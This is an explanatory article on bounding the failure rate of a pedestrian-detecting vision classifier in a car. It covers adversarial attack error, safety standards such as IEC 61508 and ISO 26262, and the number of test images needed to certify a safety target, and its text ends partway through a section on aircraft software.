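# Using adversarial attacks to bound the failure rate of a vision classifier, and why test accuracy cannot certify a safety target

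## Failure rate, test error and attack error

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, for example "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Engineers fit the network's numerical settings, called weights, to a large collection of labelled images. They then measure its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled images that were not used in the fitting. This works well enough for sorting holiday photographs, but car brakes, medical scanners and industrial robots fall under safety standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics. These standards permit failure rates so low that a test set of ordinary size cannot show whether a classifier meets them.

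Adversarial examples are images altered so slightly that people usually don't notice, but that a classifier gets wrong. An attack is a computer search for such images. Researchers developed attacks mostly with malicious opponents in mind, but an evaluator can also use them to look for a classifier's weak points. Some researchers hope the results can replace test images that would be too expensive to collect.

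### A camera that looks for pedestrians

A car's emergency brake might act on the output of a classifier that labels each image from a windscreen camera "pedestrian ahead" or "no pedestrian ahead". At 30 images a second, the classifier produces 30 × 3,600 = 108,000 labels in an hour of driving.

Systems of this kind exist, at least in simulation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the safety argument for a pedestrian emergency brake. A radar detects an object on collision course, and a neural network checks the camera image to see whether the object is a person. The paper separates two hazards. The first is a missed pedestrian, where the car fails to brake for a person. This is the more severe hazard, although the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, where the car brakes for a traffic cone or for nothing, and the driver has practically no way to counteract it. A single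 error figure combines the two, so an evaluator of a real system would compute one for each hazard. To keep the arithmetic simple, every wrong label counts as a failure below.

How often the classifier fails depends on what the camera records. SMIRK's developers specified the conditions for their system: single-lane country roads, clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a speed of no more than 70 km/h. These conditions determine which images can occur. The *operating distribution* also describes how often each image occurs, which depends, for instance, on how much of the driving is towards a low sun. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to define the quantity that a safety argument needs. This quantity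 is the *failure rate per image*, the probability that the classifier mislabels an image drawn at random from the operating distribution.

Multiplying the failure rate per image by 108,000, the number of images classified in an hour, gives the *failure rate per hour*. A classifier that mislabels one image in a thousand produces 108 wrong labels an hour on average. A failure rate is close to meaningless without its unit, because the same classifier sounds much worse when its failures are counted per hour than per image.

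The definition by Dong and colleagues assumes that successive images are independent. This is not true of video, where two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. The average of 108 errors an hour still holds, because it doesn't depend on whether the errors are related. But the errors will come in runs. The classifier may miss a person in an unusual coat forty times in a row and then make no mistake for half an hour. Such a run affects braking far more than forty scattered errors would. SMIRK's developers therefore wrote one of their requirements for short sequences of images. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at 10 images a second, the network must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

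### What the evaluator can count

Nobody can observe the failure rate directly before the car is on the road. An evaluator has only a set of labelled images, say 1,000.

The *test error* is the share of these images, unaltered, that the classifier gets wrong. If it mislabels 10, the test error is 1%. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that estimating the failure rate from this figure assumes that the test set represents the operating distribution, and that claims of high reliability require a large number of samples. An evaluator who accepts the assumption can use the sample to compute a *confidence bound*, a limit that holds for the true failure rate with a stated probability, such as 95%.

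The other quantities involve altered images. For each test image, the evaluator chooses a *perturbation set*, which contains the original and altered versions of it that have the same correct label. A typical set allows every pixel to become slightly brighter or darker. The changes have to be small or natural enough that an image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, because otherwise the classifier could change its answer without making a mistake.

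The *worst-case error* is the share of test images with at least one misclassified version in the perturbation set. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's label for an image *x*, *y* the correct label and *S*(*x*) the perturbation set. The image counts as an error if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* for some *x′* in *S*(*x*). The comparison is with the correct label, not the classifier's label for the original image, because a classifier can be stable and still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly stable under any alteration but useless.

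Computing the worst-case error exactly is usually hopeless. SMIRK's camera has 752 × 480 = 360,960 pixels. If each pixel of a greyscale image may go up one brightness step, go down one, or stay put, a single image has up to 3 to the power of 360,960 versions, a number with some 172,000 digits. An attack therefore searches the set selectively and stops when it finds a misclassified version or runs out of computing time. The *attack error* is the share of images for which it found one. (A sensible attack tries the unaltered image before anything else, so that images the classifier gets wrong anyway count too.)

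An attack can miss errors, but every error it finds is real, so the attack error never exceeds the worst-case error on the same images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model with high obscurity misclassifies many altered images that the attack fails to find. The paper contrasts this one-sided error, which makes the classifier look better than it is, with ordinary testing, where the test error scatters evenly around the true average.

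A verification program tries to prove mathematically that the perturbation set contains no misclassified version of the image. Many such programs simplify the problem by overestimating the range of outputs the classifier can produce. If no error is possible even within this larger range, the image is safe. If an error appears possible, the result is inconclusive, because the overestimate may have introduced it. The *certified error* is the share of images without a proof of safety, and it is never below the worst-case error on the same images.

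With invented numbers for the 1,000 images:

| Quantity | An image counts as an error if | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | the classifier mislabels the original | 10 | 1% |
| Attack error | the attack finds a mislabelled version | 240 | 24% |
| Worst-case error | a mislabelled version exists | 300 (the evaluator cannot see this number) | 30% |
| Certified error | no proof rules out a mislabelled version | 450 | 45% |

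In this example, the evaluator knows only that the worst-case error lies between 24% and 45%, and this range applies only to the chosen perturbation set. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats the choice of set as a source of error separate from the weakness of the attack. The commonly used set contains all images within a small distance of the original, but it leaves out many altered images that should still get the same label. In the extreme case, a classifier makes no errors inside this set, while every test image has a misclassified version just outside it.

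### How a small change produces a wrong label

A search restricted to invisible changes can still find errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts its explanation with a simple classifier that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and returns "pedestrian" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Brightening a pixel raises the sum if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

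Suppose an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by one brightness step and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change is too small to see and lowers the sum only slightly, but all 360,960 changes lower it. The total shift is the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels, so it grows with the camera's resolution while the change to each pixel stays the same. A sum that was well above the threshold ends up below it, and the classifier misses the pedestrian.

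The directed shift is large mainly because the pixel changes all push the output the same way. If each pixel instead goes up or down by one step at random, most of the pushes cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical random shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so for 360,960 pixels it is about 600 times smaller than the directed shift. Goodfellow and colleagues also conclude that random noise with an average of zero has, in many cases, essentially no effect on the output.

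A pixel's influence on a neural network's output depends on the rest of the image, so no single weight describes it. But an attacker with access to the network can compute, for one image, how slightly changing each pixel would affect the output. These responses form the gradient, which the algorithm used for training computes in one pass. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel one small step in the direction that makes the correct label less likely.

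The linear explanation of adversarial examples simplifies how real networks behave. A common type of network is linear only within small regions of the space of images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does. This contradicts the assumption that one linear approximation covers the whole step. Newer work looks at how networks store features such as textures, outlines and limbs. A network can represent more features than its internal representation has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*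 (2026) still describes their origin as an open area of research.

Few features are active at once in natural images, which keeps the interference between them low. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can construct images that activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. If so, some of the errors an attack finds may occur only on images unlike any that a camera will record.

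### Attack success as a bound

Charles Meyers, Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth argued in 2023 that sampled accuracy cannot verify a safety target in practice, because the test would need millions or even billions of images and engineers would have to repeat it after every change to the software. Meyers made the same argument in his doctoral thesis at Umeå University, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). Dust on the lens, lens flare or a failing component also alter images, and such a change could accidentally act like an attack. The researchers therefore use the attack success rate as an upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

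Meyers calculates the "failure rate" by dividing the number of errors by the computing time that the predictions or the attack took, so it is not a rate per image or per hour of driving.

Whether the bound holds depends on conditions about the images, the perturbation set and the attack. An evaluator can work out by logic alone how an upper bound would be useful, before knowing whether it holds. The *safety target* is the highest failure rate that the standard or the safety argument allows. Suppose it is one wrong label in 10 million images, which for the camera in the car means one wrong label in about 93 hours of driving.

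To *certify* the target is to show that the failure rate is below one in 10 million, which requires an upper bound below that number. To *refute* the target is to show that the failure rate is above one in 10 million, which requires a lower bound above that number. An upper bound above the target does neither. Even if the worst-case error of 30% in the table is an upper bound on the failure rate, the classifier could mislabel a quarter of all images in use or only one in a billion. An evaluator who rejects the classifier on this evidence may be prudent, since nobody has shown it to be safe, but the evidence doesn't show that it is unsafe.

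Plain testing refutes the target in this example. Ten errors in 1,000 images give a 95% lower confidence bound of roughly half a per cent, tens of thousands of times the permitted rate, if the images represent the operating distribution. Refuting a strict target often takes few test images, but certifying one takes many more, so an upper bound on the failure rate would help with certification.

The attack error is a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is at best an upper bound on the failure rate, so the attack error does not bound the failure rate in either direction. A low attack error may only mean that the search was weak, so it certifies nothing by itself. If the attack error is high, the worst-case error is high too, and the evaluator cannot certify the target with that perturbation set. The evaluator still does not know how often the car will miss a pedestrian in ordinary driving.

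An upper bound can be far above the true value, so it should not be read as an estimate. For example, "at most 100%" is a valid upper bound for every classifier. An attack uses gradients to find changes that cause errors, while dust on the lens is not directed at the classifier's weaknesses. The attack error will therefore usually be well above the error that dust causes, but it does not show by how much. So a classifier with an upper bound of 30% may fail less often on the road than one with an upper bound of 20%.

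## From a safety standard to a permitted error rate per image

The safety target of one wrong label in 10 million images was an example. Safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour of operation, or per occasion on which a protective device has to act, so an evaluator has to convert those limits into a permitted error rate per image. The conversion is a single division. Deciding which wrong labels are dangerous failures is harder, and that decision can change the target by a factor of a hundred billion. Engineers also disagree about whether the published rates apply to a neural network.

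### The published rates

IEC 61508 covers safety functions, such as stopping a press when a hand comes too near. Engineers give each function one of four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. They choose the level by comparing the risk without the function to the risk they will tolerate. In an example from IEC (2022), an accident kills one person about every 10 years, and a safety function that makes it 80 times rarer reduces this to one death in about 800 years. That function falls under SIL 1, which covers reductions of between 10 and 100 times, and each higher level adds another factor of ten.

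The standard limits a function's probability of failure per demand if the function has to act no more than once a year. If it has to act more often, or all the time, the limit applies per hour. *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching material on the standard, gives both sets of figures. The last column below, which is not in their material, divides the upper limit per hour by the 108,000 images that the car's classifier labels in an hour.

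| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low-demand mode) | Dangerous failures per hour (high-demand or continuous mode) | Upper limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

According to the British safety regulator HSE, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is the lowest rate anyone can claim for a system in continuous or high-demand mode.

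Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and has its own safety levels, ASIL A to ASIL D. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), engineers determine the level by judging how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could still keep control. The target for the car's hardware is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ at ASIL B and ASIL C. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same figures as 10 and 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

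The target rate for ASIL A is less clear, because the table that the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020) reproduces from the standard has no row for it. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which applies integrity levels to machine learning, lists ASIL A at 10⁻⁶ per hour, but its table gives approximate rates across industries, so an evaluator shouldn't quote that figure as ISO's. Even the values for the higher levels seem less binding than they look. In the 2018 tables, reproduced by Infineon, another chipmaker, the headings describe the values as a "possible source" for a target.

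The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large civil aircraft, limits catastrophic failures to an average rate "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is about one in a billion hours. Catastrophic failures cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

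The 10⁻⁹ limit is a budget for one failure condition, built from a rough accident rate and two round assumptions. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all the systems together. Adding up the rates of every hazard to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each one 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The agency adds that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that a calculation which meets it isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

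### From hours to images

Take 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4 and the hardware target for ASIL D. If every wrong label counts as a dangerous failure, the permitted failure rate per image is

10⁻⁸ ÷ 108,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or one wrong label in about 11 trillion images. A camera running day and night would take some 11,400 years to record that many. With the aviation figure, the result is ten times smaller again.

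The classifier can use only part of the permitted failure rate. IEC stresses that a SIL applies to a safety function, which runs from the sensor through the computer to the device that acts, in this case the brakes. If the camera, processor and brake hardware together use up nine tenths of the permitted rate, that leaves the classifier 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ wrong labels per image.

The arithmetic is correct even if the errors come in runs, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that every wrong label is a dangerous failure. The table gives rates for failures of the braking function, and one wrong image among the 30 in a second need not affect the brakes.

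### From a wrong label to an accident

A better calculation follows the error through to the harm. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one collision with a pedestrian in 100 million hours, again 10⁻⁸ per hour, and takes the following invented values:

| Condition | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is on collision course with the car | once in 1,000 hours |
| The driver fails to brake in time | 1 in 100 of these cases |
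| A second sensor that can trigger the brake by itself also misses the person | 1 in 10 of the remaining cases |

If the classifier never recognised anybody, the collision rate would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. The tolerated rate is 100 times lower, so the classifier can be allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 100.

(The second sensor has to be a real alternative. SMIRK's radar would not qualify, because the car never brakes unless the network also recognises a person.)

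Whether an encounter counts as a failure depends on the braking logic. Suppose the car brakes too late if the classifier misses the person in all of the last ten images, spanning a third of a second, before the latest possible braking point. If misses in successive images were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be *p*¹⁰, where *p* is the probability of missing the person in one image. Setting *p*¹⁰ = 0.01 gives *p* ≈ 0.63, so a classifier that misses pedestrians in 63% of images would pass.

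That classifier would be too unreliable to use in a car. The calculation permits such a high error rate because it assumes that misses in different images are independent. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses a woman in a dark coat against a dark hedge will probably miss her in the next image too. In the extreme case, it misses her in all ten images or in none, and *p* can then be at most 0.01. That is still about a hundred billion times the 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ from the simple division. The units differ, though, because the 0.01 applies only to images that show a pedestrian on a collision course, while the smaller number applies to every image of the drive.

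Most real classifiers will lie somewhere between the extremes. Let *r* be the probability that the classifier misses the person in the next image after it has missed them in the current one. The probability of ten misses in a row is then *p* × *r*⁹. For a classifier that misses 1% of these images, the result depends almost entirely on *r*:

| Probability of another miss after a miss (*r*) | Encounters in which all ten images are missed | Collisions per hour |
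|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 95% | 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |

All four classifiers have the same failure rate on these images, but their collision rates differ by up to eighteen orders of magnitude. An evaluator cannot distinguish them with a test set of unrelated photographs, and needs sequences instead. A requirement per sequence, like the one SMIRK's developers wrote, avoids the assumption of independence. Even assuming a constant *r* is too optimistic for some failures, because a long run of misses is a sign that the pedestrian is hard to recognise. If one pedestrian in 1,000 wears something that the network never recognises, at least one encounter in 1,000 fails, however well the network recognises everyone else.

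In aviation, the FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show they are independent, so ten misses in a row by one network would count as one failure. The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

The same problem affects the driver and the second sensor. Their failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are only correct here if they hold for the pedestrians the camera misses, and low sun dazzles drivers as well as cameras. Suppose that in these cases the driver fails one time in 10 and the second sensor one time in 2. Together they would let through one case in 20 instead of the table's one in 1,000, making the collision rate 50 times higher. The driver's figure is also doubtful because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors. Its guidance is to check that the crew will recognise the warning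 and can reasonably carry out the action in time, and then to assume that they do.

Averaging can also hide a high failure rate in rare situations. If a failure matters only in certain phases of a flight, the FAA wants the limit met in those phases, not averaged over the whole flight. A car that drives into low sun 2% of the time could have an average failure rate fifty times lower than its rate in low sun.

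An ASIL already accounts for how often the situation arises and whether the driver can cope. Starting from the ASIL's 10⁻⁸ and then adjusting for the rarity of pedestrians and the skill of the driver therefore counts both factors twice. The calculation above avoids this only because it starts from a tolerated collision rate rather than an ASIL.

Using the wrong column of the IEC table causes a similar error. The car needs the automatic brake only when a pedestrian is on a collision course and the driver fails to brake, which in the example happens once in 100,000 hours. For a car driven 400 hours a year, that is once in 250 years, so the brake is a low-demand function under IEC 61508. In the example, the classifier and the second sensor together may fail on one demand in 1,000, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Looking up the tolerated collision rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour in the per-hour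 column would wrongly put the requirement at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Ghost braking needs a separate calculation. Suppose the radar reports a harmless object on a collision course once an hour, such as a traffic cone or a sign on the outside of a bend. The hazard is less severe, so let the tolerated rate be ten times higher, 10⁻⁷ per hour, and let one ghost braking in 100 end in a rear-end collision. The driver can do practically nothing to prevent that collision, so the calculation includes no reduction for driver intervention. The classifier may then mistake one such object in 100,000 for a person, compared with the one endangered pedestrian in 100 it may fail to recognise. The limit is stricter for ghost braking, despite the lower severity, because situations that could cause it arise a thousand times as often.

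### Rates written for hardware

Many safety engineers would object to deriving a permitted error rate per image from a safety standard, because the standard's rates were written for random hardware failures and a classifier's mistakes are systematic. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time, when a degraded component breaks. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and recurs whenever the same circumstances do. IEC lists software errors as systematic. A network with fixed weights fits this description well, because it gives the same image the same label every time, and every car in the fleet gets the same weakness with the same update.

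The literature on the standards supports the objection. Lundteigen and Rausand present the hourly and per-demand rates explicitly as measures for random hardware failures. For software, they describe checklists of suitable techniques, including specification methods, programming languages and kinds of testing. The label "SIL 3" on software therefore means that engineers developed it with the techniques appropriate to a SIL 3 function, as Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* explains, not that they showed its failure rate to be below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, writes that IEC 61508 deliberately omits probabilities of systematic failure. The standard instead uses a non-numerical grade, "systematic capability", for how suitable a component is for a function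 with a given SIL. He also calls the subject controversial.

ISO 26262 follows the same division. *SISSA* (2024), a study of safety monitoring in vehicle networks, notes that the standard considers systematic failures typically hard to quantify with probabilities. The standard's part on software therefore prescribes working methods, of which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL. In an example from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), software for an ASIL C item should be able to degrade gracefully after an error, and at ASIL D it should also have an independent parallel channel. In aviation, the FAA does not count development errors as failures, though such errors may cause failures. It uses its probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards and relies on disciplined development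 for complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively.

So an evaluator cannot write that ISO 26262 requires the classifier to make fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous errors per hour. Researchers who judge neural networks by such rates, as Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth do, are applying a target written for hardware.

The software route doesn't fit a neural network well either. The code that multiplies and adds is short and may be flawless, while the mistake is in millions of weights that no engineer wrote. According to *Safely Entering the Deep*, some of ISO 26262's process requirements cannot apply to machine-learning software. One reason, according to Valentin (2022) in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, is that traditional certification often works through a program's possible execution paths, and a neural network has too many combinations for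 this to be feasible. Following all the applicable methods would therefore not establish how often the network overlooks people.

A classifier still has a failure rate, though the objection is right about where the numbers come from. Its answer to any given image is fixed, but the images it will receive vary, and the share it gets wrong is well defined, even if it is hard to measure. IEC defines safety integrity as a probability that the system performs its safety function, and says the concept was meant to cover systematic failures too. It also cites a British study of 34 incidents with control systems in chemical plants and machinery. In more than 60% of them, the primary cause was built in before the system went into service, most often through a faulty specification. The sample is small, but it suggests that a target that counts only broken components leaves out much of the danger.

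The hardware rate is also a useful comparison, even if no standard requires the classifier to match it. If the electronics are allowed one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and the classifier causes one in 1,000 hours, the money spent on reliable electronics has made the system almost no safer.

### A target for a system that works as designed

A classifier can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when the chip works and the code does what the programmers intended, because the network isn't good enough. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the hardware part of ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and expressly excludes their nominal performance.

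Carmakers have a separate standard for this gap, ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a sensor or algorithm reaches its limits. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) presents an early version of the ISO 21448 process alongside the ISO 26262 software process.

ISO 21448 best answers the objection, because it allows numerical targets for failures that are not random hardware faults. The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion, which is a level of residual risk it can justify, for example by starting from accident statistics and requiring an improvement on human drivers. It then derives a validation target to show that the criterion is met, such as the number of hours the system must drive without a certain dangerous behaviour.

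In the pedestrian example, a driver without the automatic brake hits a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer that promises to make such collisions 100 times rarer has an acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ per hour. With the same second sensor, the classifier may fail in one encounter out of 10. If the manufacturer promises to make collisions 1,000 times rarer, the criterion is 10⁻⁸ per hour and the limit is one encounter out of 100, as before.

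Unlike the targets in the SIL table, these targets are not fixed in advance by a standard, so their credibility depends on the accident data and on the manufacturer's reasons for the chosen improvement. They also apply to the vehicle's behaviour, so the evaluator still has to derive a permitted error rate for the classifier from them, which requires all the assumptions about runs of misses, drivers and second sensors.

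### The newer rules for AI

Standards bodies and lawmakers have since written documents specifically for AI. They say much more about evidence than about permitted error rates.

In 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems. It discusses when developers can use AI inside a safety function, which properties of a model create risk, and how conventional safeguards can surround an AI component. Technical reports impose no requirements, so it cannot set a binding error rate. ISO and IEC then began work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification intended to set requirements.

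For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the quality and completeness of the data, protective architecture, testing, and the argument that connects the evidence. It gives no universal performance figure, so the developer has to derive the requirement for a pedestrian classifier from the vehicle's safety requirements, much as in the calculation above.

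In 2020, the European aviation regulator EASA published a roadmap in which it expected AI to assist crews by 2025 and commercial flights to be fully autonomous by 2035. The first guidance that followed covered the least autonomous applications. Valentin describes its four main parts: an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the learning process and its data, explainability, and the mitigation of remaining risks. In 2024, EASA extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with people. None of these parts sets an error rate for a classifier. A numerical limit would still have to be based on the severity of the failure, using the same kind of table as the FAA's.

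Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest of these texts to a legal duty on accuracy. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. It doesn't define the appropriate level for each use. It also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own type-approval and aviation rules, which are to take the Act's requirements into account.

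An evaluator who needs a number therefore has to produce and defend it. For the brake in the example, a usable target would be: "On the operating distribution of encounters with a pedestrian on a collision course, the classifier misses the person in all of the last ten images in at most one encounter in 100." This target specifies the hazard, the unit and the distribution, and a critic can dispute each assumption behind the 100, whereas a bare "10⁻⁸" specifies none of these and gives a critic no assumptions to examine.

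## How many test images a safety target needs

Once a safety target has a number and a unit, an evaluator can calculate how many test images are needed to certify it. In the best case, the number is about three divided by the target, or 3,000 images for a target of one error in 1,000 and 30 million for one in 10 million. The best case requires independent images, correct labels, a test set that matches the operating distribution, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on the test. Real tests fall short of these conditions, so the evaluator usually needs more images or can claim less.

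### A test without a single error

Let *p* be the classifier's failure rate per image, and suppose the evaluator draws *n* images independently from the operating distribution. The classifier gets each image right with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect score on a short test is therefore weak evidence that *p* is low. For example, a classifier that mislabels 1 in 1,000 images on average has a 90% chance of labelling 100 images correctly.

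To certify a target, the evaluator makes the test so long that a classifier with a failure rate exactly at the limit would rarely get a perfect score. At the usual confidence level of 95%, that means at most one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Conversely, if the classifier makes no errors on *n* images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

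CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, has a test set of 10,000 images. Labelling all of them correctly would give an upper bound of 3/10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per image, the lowest that 10,000 images can support at this confidence level. A classifier with that failure rate would mislabel about 32 of the 108,000 images a camera produces each hour.

The table shows how many images stricter targets need and how long a camera taking 30 images a second would have to record to collect enough for the error-free test.

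| Safety target per image | Images needed with no errors | Images needed with one error | Film for the error-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 28 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 116 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 3.2 years |
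| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 47 billion | 32 years |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion | 470 billion | 320 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 3,200 years |
| 10⁻¹³ | 30 trillion | 47 trillion | 32,000 years |

Under the strictest target for the car, every wrong label counts as a dangerous failure, and the limit is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Certifying that target takes 3.2 × 10¹³ images without an error, or about 34,000 years of video.

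Even these numbers are optimistic for the manufacturer, because a classifier that only just meets the target will, by design, pass the test only one time in 20. A classifier with half the permitted failure rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a classifier needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the target.

The size of the test depends heavily on the unit of the target. The target per encounter allowed at most one encounter in 100 in which the classifier missed an endangered pedestrian in all of the last ten images. The same formula requires 299 encounters without such a failure. If a pedestrian is on a collision course once in 1,000 hours, the test takes about 300,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 test cars would complete in nine months at 400 hours a year each. The limit for ghost braking was one object in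 100,000, with one such object an hour, so certifying it also takes about 300,000 hours. This is expensive, but a large manufacturer could afford it. The evaluator would still need separate evidence for the failure rates of the driver and the second sensor, because the target of one in 100 depends on them.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

Most classifiers make at least one error in a long test. In 1934, the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published a method for calculating exact bounds in this case. For *k* errors in *n* images, the upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *k* errors or fewer would have a probability of only 5%:

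Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) of C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of *n*. With no errors, only the first term remains and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The lower bound is the failure rate at which *k* or more errors would have a probability of 5%. A two-sided interval uses 2.5% for each bound, so the total is still 5%.

Suppose the classifier gets 4 of 10,000 images wrong. The test error is 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻³ per image. This rules out the claim that the classifier meets any target stricter than 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Even one error in 10,000 images would rule out a target of one in a million, because the one-sided lower bound would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

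Whether this test certifies a target of 10⁻³ depends on which bound the evaluator chose. The upper end of the interval is 1.02 × 10⁻³, slightly above the target, but the one-sided upper bound is 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is below it. Either bound is legitimate, but the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the result.

Each error raises the number of images needed for certification, from 3/*p* with no errors (the rule of three) to 4.7/*p* with one, 6.3/*p* with two, 9.2/*p* with four and 17/*p* with ten. Planning an error-free test and then extending it if an error turns up gives the classifier a second chance to pass. If the target is 10⁻³, a classifier with exactly that failure rate passes the 3,000-image test 5% of the time. If the evaluator responds to one error by continuing to 4,700 images, the overall chance of passing rises to about 7.6%.

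### Aircraft software and driverless cars

At NASA, Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to conventional aircraft control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed that the program gives a wrong output with a constant probability *p* on each input. With *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. For a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second, a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

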